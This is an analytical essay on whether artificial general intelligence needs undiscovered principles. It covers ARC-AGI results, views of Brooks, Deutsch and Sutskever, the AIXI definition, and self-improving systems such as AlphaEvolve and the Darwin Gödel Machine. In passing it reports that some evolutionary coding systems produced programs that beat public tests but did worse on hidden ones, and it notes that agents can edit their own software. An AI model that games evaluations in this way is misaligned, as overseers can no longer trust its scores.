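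He is still unimpressed by language models. In May 2026, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* (2026), he said that real intelligence appears when someone solves a new problem without prior training, and that accumulated knowledge and skills do not count. Oriol Vinyals, one of the leaders of Google's Gemini models, said he would probably have called the current models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier, but that they still cannot learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs.

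### Adding rules to networks

Marcus thinks that neural networks need help from symbolic methods, which use explicit rules and variables as algebra does. In the 1990s he trained small networks to copy binary numbers but showed them only even ones, which end in 0. Given the odd number 1111, a network would typically answer 1110, because the unit for the last digit had only learned to produce a 0. The rule "output = input" contains a variable, so it works for every number, including those not used in training.

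As a remedy, he proposes a hybrid in which networks handle perception and intuition while symbolic programs handle rules and exact inference. In Brodsky's *Beyond big models*, Francesca Rossi, a past president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), describes a version IBM has explored, in which a language model proposes an answer and a symbolic component checks whether it makes logical sense. Hassabis is also interested in hybrids. One of his examples is DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, which used networks to suggest moves and judge positions, and a separate search program to explore where the moves might lead.

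Of the proposed remedies, this one most plainly combines known methods, since logic programs and tree search are both older than deep learning. But in its report on the future of AI research, AAAI (2025) lists as open questions how best to integrate language models with symbolic reasoning and whether AGI-level reasoning will require breakthroughs beyond both.

Current systems already have some of what Marcus asked for. When a language model writes a program and its harness runs it, a neural network is using a symbolic tool. Supporters of scaling count this as a success for language models, though Marcus could credit the hybrid approach. The combination is looser than in AlphaGo, where the search ran on every move, because the language model controls when a program is written and whether its result is used.

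Marcus argued in 2022 that scaling would not lead to AGI and that new architectures were necessary. In March 2026 he claimed some vindication. Marcus's *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* quotes Altman as betting that a new architecture will be found that improves on transformers as much as transformers improved on LSTM. Fourteen months earlier, Altman had said that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. The quotation does not fully support the title, because someone can expect a better architecture without thinking that AGI depends on it. Marcus, who accepts Hassabis's demanding definition of AGI, does not expect AGI this decade.

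### What AI researchers said in 2025

Many researchers had similar doubts when AAAI surveyed its community for the 2025 report. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% of respondents thought AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to come from what the survey called "scaling up current AI approaches". That wording is broader than the article's title, which mentions only language models.

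The survey had 475 respondents. About a fifth were students, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% worked in corporate research. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on, and only slightly more than 55% answered those on reasoning. If a similar share answered the question about AGI, the 76% would be roughly 200 people. AAAI prepared the study between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when models trained to reason at length were new.

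The question did not cover what would succeed if scaling failed, so respondents who expected a new principle and those who expected a recombination of existing methods could both answer "very unlikely". It also did not define how much a "current approach" can be modified and still be current. Some respondents might count a language model with a harness, a long-term memory and a logic checker as a current approach, while others might not.

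Many of these skeptics about scaling were probably hoping for a combination of methods they already knew. Symbolic techniques are the oldest in the field, and 61.8% of respondents said that a system would need them for at least half of its techniques to reach human-level reasoning, though it is unclear how anyone would measure such a share. In addition, 76.9% considered it very important to integrate learning with reasoning.

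### Testing the claim on ARC-AGI

The closest thing to an experiment on this question began in November 2019, when the AI researcher François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. He later founded the ARC Prize with Mike Knoop, a co-founder of Zapier, and they offered more than $1 million for open solutions that scored above 85%. "Scale is not all you need. New ideas are needed," Knoop said when GPT-4o was a leading model, in an interview that forms the basis of Sequoia Capital's *The New Ideas Needed for AGI*. He described what language models do as very elaborate memorization. He thought that a transformer could in principle carry out long, exact deductions, but that nobody had the right algorithm for teaching it to.

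Each ARC puzzle shows about three to five pairs of small coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, short red lines act as mirrors, and the solver must draw the reflections of some blue-green diamonds. The puzzles require no knowledge beyond a sense of objects, numbers, simple geometry and purpose. The solver has two attempts and must get every square right. The organisers keep the puzzles used for official scoring hidden.

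*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 82 approaches, reports that the best programs scored below 20% on the original ARC puzzles for five years. Scores then rose rapidly, and OpenAI's o3 model made the breakthrough in December 2024, at a cost of about $4,500 per puzzle. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with puzzles that are harder to solve by trying many rules. Most of the original puzzles need only one or two steps, while in the new ones each step often depends on the previous step's result, and a symbol may mean different things in different places.

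The table shows the position in February 2026. The competition limits how much computing an entry can use, but no such limit applies to the commercial models.

| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 77% (online workers, public puzzles) | 60% |
| Best competition entry | 55.5% (2024) | 24.0% (2025) |
| Best commercial model, Gemini 3 Deep Think | over 96%, at $7.17 per puzzle | 84.6%, at $13.62 per puzzle |

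Several methods produced these gains, including test-time training and the reinforcement learning that produced reasoning models. In test-time training, a program turns a single puzzle's few given pairs into many practice examples, for instance by rotating the grids and swapping the colours, and briefly trains the network on them before answering that puzzle. The best open-source entry of 2024 reached 53.5% this way.

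A third method is the refinement loop, in which the system proposes a rule, checks it against the given pairs and revises it until it fits. The company Poetiq built such a loop around Google's existing Gemini 3 Pro model and reached 54% on ARC-AGI-2, at $30 per puzzle. Some very small networks also did well. The Tiny Recursive Model, which has only 7 million adjustable weights, scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 by repeatedly improving its draft answer. CompressARC, which has 76,000 weights and looks for the shortest description of a puzzle, scored 20% to 34%.

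Knoop was right that making the models of 2024 larger would not be enough. Systems improved when they could compute for longer, check their work and learn from the puzzle they were solving. But these methods have clear precedents. Generating answers and testing them is one of the oldest techniques in AI. Léon Bottou and Vladimir Vapnik proposed in 1992 that a program should train a fresh model on the examples nearest to each new case, and the principle of preferring the shortest description goes back to the 1970s. The training of reasoning models is the hardest case to classify. Reinforcement learning and the transformer were both well known, but until about 2024 nobody had shown publicly that combining them in this way would work so well at large scale. On balance, these advances look more like recombinations of existing methods than new principles, although somebody still had to discover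 which combinations worked.

Vahdati and colleagues find that every family of methods scores two to three times lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1. They interpret this more pessimistically, as a sign that all of them share a fundamental weakness in combining rules. This inference is weak because a harder test lowers everyone's score. People also did worse on the second version, though the two human studies tested different groups under different conditions. Their survey also reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think scored only about 12 percentage points lower on ARC-AGI-2.

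Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, so in his view a system that needs enormous resources to reach the right answer has not shown much intelligence. After o3's result, he wrote that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. By that standard, solving one version of ARC does not establish AGI, and he has to look for new tasks, as he did with ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6 Astra's high scores on that version suggest that such tasks are becoming harder to find.

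The efficiency argument is weaker when efficiency is measured in money. The cost of a high score on ARC-AGI-1 fell about 390-fold in a year, from o3 to GPT-5.2 Pro, largely because the later model ran fewer attempts in parallel. Vahdati and colleagues estimate that the cheapest leading models still cost 20 to 40 times as much as human effort. If costs fell even tenfold each year, that gap would close in less than two years.

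The view that named problems remain unsolved is stronger when it concerns how much experience a system needs to learn. The winners of the 2025 competition needed hundreds of thousands of artificial puzzles to reach 24% on ARC-AGI-2. The people who averaged 60% had a lifetime of seeing and handling objects, but hardly any of them can have practised on coloured grids.

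## The view that the decisive problems have not been identified

Researchers usually decide what AI lacks by watching current systems fail or by comparing them with the human mind. Both methods can miss problems. A system that fails early does not reveal the problems it would have met later. For example, a robot that cannot open the kitchen door never shows whether it could cook. The human mind is the only general intelligence available to study, so it is hard to tell which of its features general intelligence requires.

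Some people who list the requirements for general intelligence acknowledge that their lists are incomplete. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) draws 23 requirements from AI research, anthropology, law and economics, and uses speculative fiction to look for candidates. Subhomoy Bakshi, a lawyer in New Delhi, calls the list a map of candidates and says it is not complete. The computer scientist Jeff Clune asked in 2019 whether researchers could ever find all the necessary components by hand.

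A list of open problems has a serious gap only if it omits a decisive one. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, the physicist David Deutsch and the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever have each suggested that something fundamental is missing, though they disagree about what sort of thing it is.

### Brooks and the idea nobody has had

Brooks (2001), in *The relationship between matter and life*, an essay in *Nature*, asked why models of living things never work as well as living things do. Physicists could use programs to accurately predict the behaviour of a fluid or a nuclear explosion. Programs from AI and from artificial life, a field that imitates processes such as reproduction and evolution, were useful, but nobody would have mistaken any of them for an organism for more than an instant. Brooks considered four explanations.

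1. A few parameters are wrong. Neural networks might work much better with five layers, for example, than with the three that were then standard.
2. The models are too simple. Researchers have all the ideas and components but have not yet put enough of them together in one place.
3. Computers are too slow.
4. The models lack something fundamental that nobody has imagined.

The second explanation is the recombination view. Brooks thought it unlikely to hold across so many different parts of biology. He also doubted the first, because someone should already have stumbled on the right settings. He had a good example of the third from chess. A 1965 program contained the essential ideas of IBM's Deep Blue but could examine only a few thousand moves per second, while Deep Blue examined 200 million. When Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, Kasparov thought it played as though it had a plan, although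 it had no planning stage.

To illustrate the fourth explanation, Brooks imagined programmers who simulate bouncing objects without knowing about mass. The objects fall correctly because, without air, light and heavy things fall at the same rate. The error appears only when objects collide, so anyone who tested the program on falling alone would conclude that it was complete.

The missing feature could be an unknown physical ingredient, which Brooks called "new stuff", or "new mathematics", a way of describing familiar matter that nobody has thought of. He illustrated the second possibility with a society that has been isolated for a century, has never invented computers, and comes across a working one. Its scientists would probably have to reinvent the idea of computation before they could explain the machine, yet a good mathematician of the 1890s could have learned that idea in a few days.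 A missing principle might therefore be quite easy to understand even if it is very hard to find.

Brooks suggested that such a principle might allow computers to separate objects from their background, read facial expressions and recognise objects in general. No vision system of the time did any of these well. Computers can now do all three, and the decisive step came in 2012 with AlexNet, a network that Sutskever helped to build. It had eight layers, ran on two graphics processors and learned from more than a million labelled photographs. Its success seems to fit a mixture of the first and third explanations. Brooks also wanted to understand how perception works, which nobody fully understands. But his sense that something unimagined was missing did not accurately predict what engineers would need.

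### Deutsch and the creation of explanations

Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, thinks the obstacle is philosophical. In his essay "Creative blocks" (Oxford Martin School, 2012, abridged), he argues that AGI must be possible because a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can imitate any physical process, including those in a brain. Yet he thought the field had made no progress in six decades, and that nobody in 2012 was any better at programming an AGI than Alan Turing would have been.

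Deutsch thinks the missing piece is an account of how people create explanations. He follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists notice a problem, guess at an explanation and then criticise the guess, rather than extracting theories from data. The full essay gives an everyday example. Deutsch had seen thousands of calendars on which the year began with 19. Extending that pattern would have predicted another 19, but he was not surprised when a year began with 20, because he had an explanation of how calendars work.

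Deutsch (2019) makes a related objection to Bayesian updating, the rule for revising probabilities when new evidence arrives. Suppose a detective gives three suspects probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. The rule can change those probabilities as evidence comes in, but it can't add a fourth suspect unless somebody thinks of one.

This objection is weaker against systems that generate their own candidates. A language model can propose a new rule for an ARC puzzle, test it and revise it, which at least resembles conjecture and criticism. Deutsch could reply that the training data already contained the materials for the guess. His view belongs in this section because, although he calls the missing ability creativity, he has not said precisely what a program must do to count as creative, and he believes nobody can begin to specify it without Popper's philosophy.

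Deutsch nevertheless thinks a single idea could be enough. He argues that humans can create explanations and apes cannot, so the information for doing it must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. There are about 35 million single-letter differences, though most of them probably have nothing to do with thought. The argument also covers only the last step, from the abilities humans share with chimpanzees to the ability to create explanations. It gives no reason to think the shared abilities are easy to build.

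The claim of no progress at all is the weakest part of Deutsch's case. A reader annotating the essay in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* objected that probabilistic models, including some neural networks, were a very important advance. Deutsch holds that progress in AI is not progress in AGI, according to *Knowledge creation and its risks*, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's summary of one of his talks.

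### Sutskever and the unexplained gap in generalization

Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI). In November 2025 he said, in Patel's *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He described a model that may do very well on hard tests but introduces a second bug when asked to fix one. When the user complains about the second bug, the model brings back the first.

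Sutskever suspects that this is partly because developers choose training tasks with the tests in mind. He described two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. He and his interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, both expected the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever said that models are like the first, only more so.

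Sutskever infers that humans have a better method of learning than models, and not only better inherited knowledge. Evolution may have given children a great deal of help with seeing and moving, which our ancestors needed to do for hundreds of millions of years. But our ancestors did no algebra or programming, and people still learn these skills reliably from little data. The inference is reasonable but not secure, since mathematics and programming may draw on much older abilities, such as language and spatial reasoning.

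Sutskever does not think a value function alone is the answer either. A value function estimates how well a task is going before it is finished, so a model can abandon a bad line of reasoning after a thousand steps and learn from the mistake without waiting for a final score. Sutskever expects this to make training more efficient, but says a system could do the same things without a value function, only more slowly.

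Poor generalization, the symptom Sutskever describes, was already on Bouchard's list of problems, but Sutskever considers its cause unknown. He says that he has opinions about the principle behind human learning but that circumstances make it hard to discuss them, so the principle remains unidentified for everyone else. He also allows that human neurons may do more computing than researchers think, which could make the problem harder.

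Sutskever expected current methods to go some distance and then "peter out". Three days after the interview appeared, he clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing, according to The Decoder (2025). Transformer says there is little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon, and calls the skeptics' case a hunch. Sutskever's clarified view is compatible with that lack of evidence, since a method can keep improving and still be missing something.

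### Three obstacles that surfaced late

The historical record supports this view more firmly than intuition does. At least three important obstacles became clear only after researchers tried to make a method work.

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the first, the frame problem, in 1969. While using logic to prove that one person could telephone another, they found they had to assume that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. Logic alone does not imply that a fact stays true after an action, so a programmer has to state it. With 100 possible actions and 1,000 facts about the world, that might take 100,000 statements. McCarthy and Hayes found the problem by writing out one careful proof and did not need a working robot.

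Two years later, the planning program STRIPS used the convention that an action changes only the facts listed in its description. In 1991 Raymond Reiter showed how to get a similar result within logic under certain restrictions, with roughly one rule for each changeable fact. That largely solved the technical problem. Philosophers such as Daniel Dennett saw a wider problem of how a mind knows which beliefs to reconsider after an event. Neural networks don't need handwritten rules, but they can still overlook a relevant change.

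The second obstacle came from training. Backpropagation sends an error signal backwards through a network and multiplies it by some factor at every step. If the factor is 0.9, then after 100 steps the signal is

0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00003

and the network learns almost nothing from early events. With a factor of 1.1 the signal grows about 14,000-fold, which is no more useful. Researchers had seen recurrent networks fail to connect distant events before Hochreiter explained the reason in his 1991 thesis. His explanation suggested a remedy. The LSTM, which followed in 1997, has an internal path on which the factor is exactly one. Residual connections later did a similar job in very deep networks, and for most practical purposes the problem is now solved.

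Adversarial examples, the third obstacle, are still a problem. In December 2013 Christian Szegedy, Sutskever and colleagues reported that altering a photograph too slightly for a person to notice could make a good image classifier label almost anything an ostrich. Earlier classifiers made so many ordinary mistakes that this weakness was easy to miss, although researchers had been studying since about 2004 how spammers evade filters.

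A year later, Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy offered an explanation that needs only simple arithmetic. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum of them, with weights averaging 0.01 in size. An attacker who shifts every number by 0.007, less than two of the usual 256 levels of brightness, and always in the direction that raises the score, changes it by

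150,528 × 0.01 × 0.007 ≈ 10.5

Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out and change the score by only about 0.03. Training on altered images helps, but by 2024 the best defence that Brian Bartoldson and colleagues could build classified only about 74% of small test images correctly under a standard attack. Ordinary networks classify nearly all of these images correctly when the images are unaltered. Related attacks also work on chatbots.

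Important problems do appear unexpectedly, and modest changes solve some of them once somebody has stated them. STRIPS handled the frame problem with a convention, and LSTM handled vanishing gradients with a path that multiplies the error signal by one. Adversarial examples remained unsolved, but AI systems still became far more capable. This history is good evidence that today's lists of problems are incomplete, but much weaker evidence that a missing problem will be decisive.

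### An exact definition of the best possible agent

One theoretical reply is that the whole problem has already been stated. In 2000 Marcus Hutter defined an agent called AIXI that would do as well as possible, on average, across every environment a computer program can describe. If the definition is right, no deep problem about the nature of general intelligence remains unidentified, and the remaining task is to approximate AIXI on real computers.

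At each step, AIXI takes an action a and receives an observation o and a reward r. It first gives a weight to every possible history up to some final step m:

w = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), over all programs q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ

U is a universal computer, one that can run any program. Each program q is a possible environment, and it counts toward w only if it would answer the actions a₁ to aₘ with exactly those observations and rewards. ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so AIXI favours simple explanations but never rules out a complicated one that fits. At step k, it then chooses

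aₖ = arg max{aₖ} Σ{oₖrₖ} … max{aₘ} Σ{oₘrₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) · w

The braces show what each operation covers. Each Σ adds up the possible observations and rewards, counting likely ones more heavily, and each max represents the assumption that the agent will also choose well later. The bracket contains the total reward from now until step m. "Arg max" means AIXI takes the present action with the highest result.

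Suppose an agent must choose between two doors, and only two programs fit everything the agent has seen. The first program is 10 bits long and predicts a reward of 1 for the left door and 0 for the right. The second is 12 bits long and predicts 0 for the left door and 3 for the right. The shorter program has four times the weight, so the agent gives the two programs probabilities of 80% and 20%. The expected reward is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for the left door and 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 for the right, so the agent goes left. If the second program predicted a reward of 5 for the right door, that door's expected reward would be 1.0 and the agent would go right.

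AIXI partly answers Deutsch's objection to Bayesian updating. It never has to generate a new hypothesis because its list contains every computable hypothesis from the start. In practice, nobody can write out that list, and Deutsch holds that finding the few hypotheses worth considering takes creativity.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose co-authors include Hutter and Shane Legg, calls this endpoint of machine intelligence "theoretically well understood". Researchers have also built working approximations, including a small one by Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues in 2011 that learned tic-tac-toe, a simplified poker and a cut-down Pac-Man without being told the rules.

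### Where the definition falls short

The most obvious objection is that no computer can run AIXI. Some programs never finish, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all of them. Hutter therefore defined a version that considers only programs up to l bits long and gives each a time limit. The number of programs doubles with every extra bit, so at 100 bits there are about 10³⁰ of them. A machine that tested a billion billion per second would need about 40,000 years to choose one action.

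Faster computers would not make this kind of search practical. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that effective computing power, which includes gains from better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Even if the search benefited from all of that growth, the maximum program length it could cover would increase by only 3.3 bits a year. Getting from 100 bits to 8,000, or one kilobyte, would take more than 2,000 years.

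So the approximation has to be clever, and the definition gives little guidance on how to design it. The same is true of chess and Go, where perfect play has a simple exact definition: examine every continuation to the end and assume that each side chooses its best move. In chess, fast hardware and a good deal of engineering approximated this well enough to beat the world champion. Brooks predicted in 2001 that brute-force search alone would not produce a good Go player even on a computer as powerful as a brain, and AlphaGo did need learned networks to guide its search. The hardest part of Go remained unsolved despite the exact definition, and this could also happen with AGI.

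AIXI's behaviour also depends on its prior, the weights it initially gives to possible worlds. A program's length varies with the programming language, so a different choice of U gives different weights. With enough data, the choice often matters little for prediction, but an acting agent partly decides what data it gets. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that a bad prior can keep AIXI from correcting its mistakes. If the prior gives high weight to a world in which doing anything except sitting still ends all reward forever, and sitting still brings a little reward, AIXI may never move and so never find out that it was wrong. Making an agent explore can help, but exploration is dangerous where some mistakes are permanent.

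The third objection is that AIXI is separate from its environment. It sends actions and receives observations, but nothing in the environment can alter its computation. A real robot can drop a weight on its own processor, and a coding agent can edit the software that runs it. AIXI cannot represent such events properly because its formula assumes that it will still be there to choose the next action. Its hypotheses also do not include AIXI itself, because they are all computable and AIXI is not, so it cannot exactly model a world that contains another AIXI.

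The formal work contributed more to some of these objections than to others. Researchers knew about uncomputability long before Hutter, and had known since the 1960s that the choice of language affects such weights. The proof that a bad prior can trap the agent indefinitely was new. The problem of an agent that is part of its own environment resembles older problems in philosophy, but AIXI made it precise enough to study. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed a definition of intelligence for such agents in 2012, and Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant later divided the problem into several parts under the name "embedded agency".

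AIXI therefore gives some support to both sides. It is a serious attempt to define the whole goal, and it revealed problems that were not on earlier lists. These problems may matter more for understanding an AGI than for building one, because engineers have already built agents that can inspect and change the machines they run on, without a theory of embedded agency.

### What would refute the view

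Only a finished AGI, built without any new principle, would refute the bare claim that a decisive problem remains unidentified. Searching for such a problem and failing to find it would not be enough. Likewise, nobody can confirm that nothing is missing until the system works. Statistical methods can roughly estimate how many items a list has missed, but not whether any of them is decisive.

Brooks, in *What is it that makes something alive?*, treats the failure to build a living machine as evidence that scientists do not understand life. But by his own reasoning in a 2001 essay, slow computers or wrong parameters could produce the same failure. That essay contains a better test. If any of his first three explanations for the failure is correct, he wrote, progress should be rapid once somebody finds the fix, and the details should not particularly surprise anyone. In Edge's *A Talk with Rodney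 Brooks*, he says that his question may have no answer.

Deutsch has agreed that a future GPT-8 would be convincing as AGI if it had worked out quantum gravity and could explain how it did so and why it chose that problem, Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI if it* reports. Altman put this test to him on 24 September 2025, according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*. The choice of problem matters to Deutsch because he thinks human thought is mainly about choosing motivations, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your*.

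A system that passed that test without using a new principle would refute Deutsch's view that present methods lead nowhere near AGI, but a failure would prove little, since no person has solved quantum gravity either. Recent mathematics by AI comes closer to his standard than anything available in 2012. Genewein and colleagues cite an AI-generated proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and hundreds of other AI-written manuscripts. But people had posed the most famous of the problems these manuscripts address long before. A system that found an important question nobody had asked, and could explain why it was worth answering, would be stronger evidence against Deutsch.

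Sutskever's claim is the easiest to test, because learning speed is measurable. Researchers could give a model and a group of people an unfamiliar job, with the same instructions and the same amount of practice, and compare how well they do it afterwards. If models built with present methods matched the people across many such jobs, he would be wrong about the missing principle. GPT-6 Astra's high scores on ARC-AGI-3 count somewhat against him, although exploring a small game is much easier than learning a profession. He expected a system that learns as well as a person to arrive in 5 to 20 years, or between 2030 and 2045. If his own company, SSI, builds one, it will have to publish enough for others to see whether the system contains a new principle.

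## The view that machines can find the missing methods

Most researchers who list what AI lacks expect people to supply it. Jeff Clune, then at Uber AI Labs and the University of Wyoming, thought machines might find the missing methods sooner. *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) describes the usual approach as the manual path, on which people discover the components of intelligence one by one and then work out how to combine them. His alternative is an AI-generating algorithm (AI-GA), a program that searches for the components and their arrangement by itself. If such a program worked, nobody would need a complete list of missing methods, and an unidentified problem would matter only if the program failed to solve it.

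### What an AI-generating algorithm would automate

Clune wants to automate three jobs that people now do, which he calls pillars.

- **Designing the network.** A program generates many architectures, trains each one, and makes variations of those that learn best.
- **Designing the learning algorithm.** This is meta-learning. In one version, an outer program looks for starting weights from which a network can pick up any of a family of tasks in a few steps. In another, it trains a recurrent network on many tasks until the network can learn a new one through its internal activity alone, with its weights fixed.
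- **Creating the training environments.** A learner needs tasks of the right difficulty in the right order, and Clune thinks people could never write enough of them.

He considers environments the hardest to automate. His group's early attempt, the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET), starts with a simulated robot on an easy obstacle course. When the robot does well, the program copies the course and changes it slightly, perhaps by widening a gap. It keeps the new course only if some robot can make progress on it and it isn't too easy for any of them. A copy of the robot that does best on the new course then trains there, while the original keeps training on the old one. The program often replaced a robot that was stuck on one course with a better one that had trained on another.

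Clune argues that rewarding learners directly for being intelligent fails, using an example from Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman. Someone who tried to breed intelligence from bacteria by giving them IQ tests would learn nothing from the scores, because every bacterium would get zero. Rewarding a score can also steer work in the wrong direction. Microwave ovens came out of work on radar, and a prize for heating food faster would not have led engineers to radar. Clune therefore prefers a process that keeps producing new challenges, in the hope that general intelligence eventually emerges as the solution to some of them.

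But the program that creates the challenges also needs a goal, and Clune says he does not know what it should be. His best suggestion is to reward an environment if learners trained in other environments master it faster than beginners do, but still have something to learn there. His proposal thus replaces a long list of research problems with a shorter one, which he expects to be easier but which includes at least one problem he considers deep and unsolved.

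### The arguments from computer vision and evolution

Clune's main historical argument comes from computer vision. Programmers first tried to write rules for recognising objects. Later they wrote detectors for edges and textures by hand and let a learning algorithm decide how to use them. From about 2012, networks learned the detectors too, and did better. Clune expects learned methods to replace hand-designed ones in machine learning itself. In 2019 he pointed out that the best architecture for ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, had come from an automated search.

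Networks now learn far more than they did in 2019, but people still choose most of their architectures and learning algorithms. Eight people designed the transformer by hand in 2017, and no automatically discovered architecture has displaced it.

His other argument is that the approach has already worked once. Darwinian evolution is a simple process with no understanding of intelligence, and it produced the human mind. It also had a whole planet and billions of years. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated in 2020 that repeating the relevant computation would take about 10⁴¹ arithmetic operations. The largest training runs have reached roughly 10²⁷. Genewein and colleagues put the growth in computation for such runs at about fourfold a year over the past decade. At that rate, closing a gap of 10¹⁴ would take

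14 / log₁₀ 4 ≈ 23 years

and spending would have to keep rising quickly throughout. Clune is betting on a shortcut. He thinks researchers can work out what made evolution productive and leave out the rest, and each tenfold saving would bring the date forward by about 20 months.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom raised a subtler difficulty in 2012. Intelligent observers exist only on planets where intelligence evolved, so we would see evolution's success here even if it had failed on a vast number of other planets. That success shows that evolution can produce intelligence, but it is much weaker evidence of how often it does.

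### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, applies a similar idea to a narrower task. It evolves computer programs, using a language model to generate the mutations. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) and *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describe the cycle, which runs roughly as follows.

1. A person writes a description of the problem, a simple program that solves it badly, and an evaluator, which is code that gives any candidate program a score.
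2. The system selects some of the better programs found so far and puts them in a prompt.
3. The language model proposes changes to the code.
4. A computer runs each altered program, and the evaluator scores it.
5. Correct programs with high scores go into the database for later rounds. The system also keeps some variety, for example in the length of the programs, so that the search does not settle too early on one approach.

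Google reported that AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best earlier method that could also be applied repeatedly to the blocks of larger matrices dated from 1969 and needed 49. Another program AlphaEvolve found recovered about 0.7% of the computing capacity in Google's data centres by scheduling jobs better. In a small case of AI improving AI, AlphaEvolve also sped up a calculation used to train Gemini, the family of models on which it ran, and cut the total training time by 1%.

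Experts still spent many months finding the hidden constraints and scoring rules that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions, according to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematical work with the system. An evaluator for matrix multiplication only has to check the answer and count the steps, but nobody has an evaluator that can score how close a few hundred lines of code come to human-like learning.

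It is hard to judge from AlphaEvolve's final scores whether its discoveries are recombinations, because a higher score might come from a new algorithm, a mixture of ideas the language model already contained, or just better-chosen numbers. Open systems can do comparable work, and *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined the whole search in four open systems of the same kind, recording 121 runs on 16 problems in mathematics and programming. They used a language model to label every change, and its labels agreed well with those of people who checked a sample of 200.

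The systems most often adjusted numerical settings. Changes to a program's structure were rarer but more likely to raise the score. About 30% of the lines the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier in the same run. The winning program was typically four to six changes away from the one a person had supplied, and most of the other attempts produced nothing useful. In the programming contests, two of the four systems often found programs that scored better on the public tests but worse on the hidden ones.

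So these searches mostly tune and recombine existing methods. They can still produce something new, as the 48-step multiplication shows, and that would be enough if AGI needs only an untried combination. There is much less evidence that they can find a new principle.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

AlphaEvolve improves whatever program a person gives it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which has Clune as a senior author, describes a system that improves its own code. The name refers to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead.

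The system begins with a single coding agent, made up of a language model and a harness with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Each round has four steps.

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favours high scorers that have few descendants, so an agent that scores 30% and has none may have a better chance than one that scores 40% and has seven.
2. The parent studies the records of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
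3. It edits a copy of its own code to add the feature.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The system keeps the weaker agents because one of them may have a feature that becomes useful several generations later. After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, a test made from real software faults, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Versions without an archive, or in which the agent making the changes never improved, did worse.

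The language model's weights stayed fixed, so all of the gain came from the harness. The system gave itself better editing tools, a way to manage long inputs and a step for reviewing its own attempts. Human engineers already used similar methods. In late 2024 Anthropic had reported 49% on SWE-bench for the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a simple harness written by its staff. The conditions were not identical, but the comparison suggests that the search, from a deliberately weak start, produced a harness roughly as good as one built by skilled engineers.

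The system also could not change its search procedure, the rules for keeping agents and choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues say that an agent could in principle rewrite its own training program and train a new model, but they left this for later because of the cost. The experiment therefore covers only the software around a model, while many of the problems on the lists of Hassabis and Bouchard concern the model's own learning.

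### How much AI research machines already do

Research questions rarely come with an evaluator. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 two questions from unpublished research, so the agents could not have read the answers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers who had done the original work rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions ended similarly. Two cases are too few to give a failure rate, and researchers may be too critical of a machine's work on their own question. Even so, the agents seem to have been much better at carrying out experiments than at judging which results were worth having.

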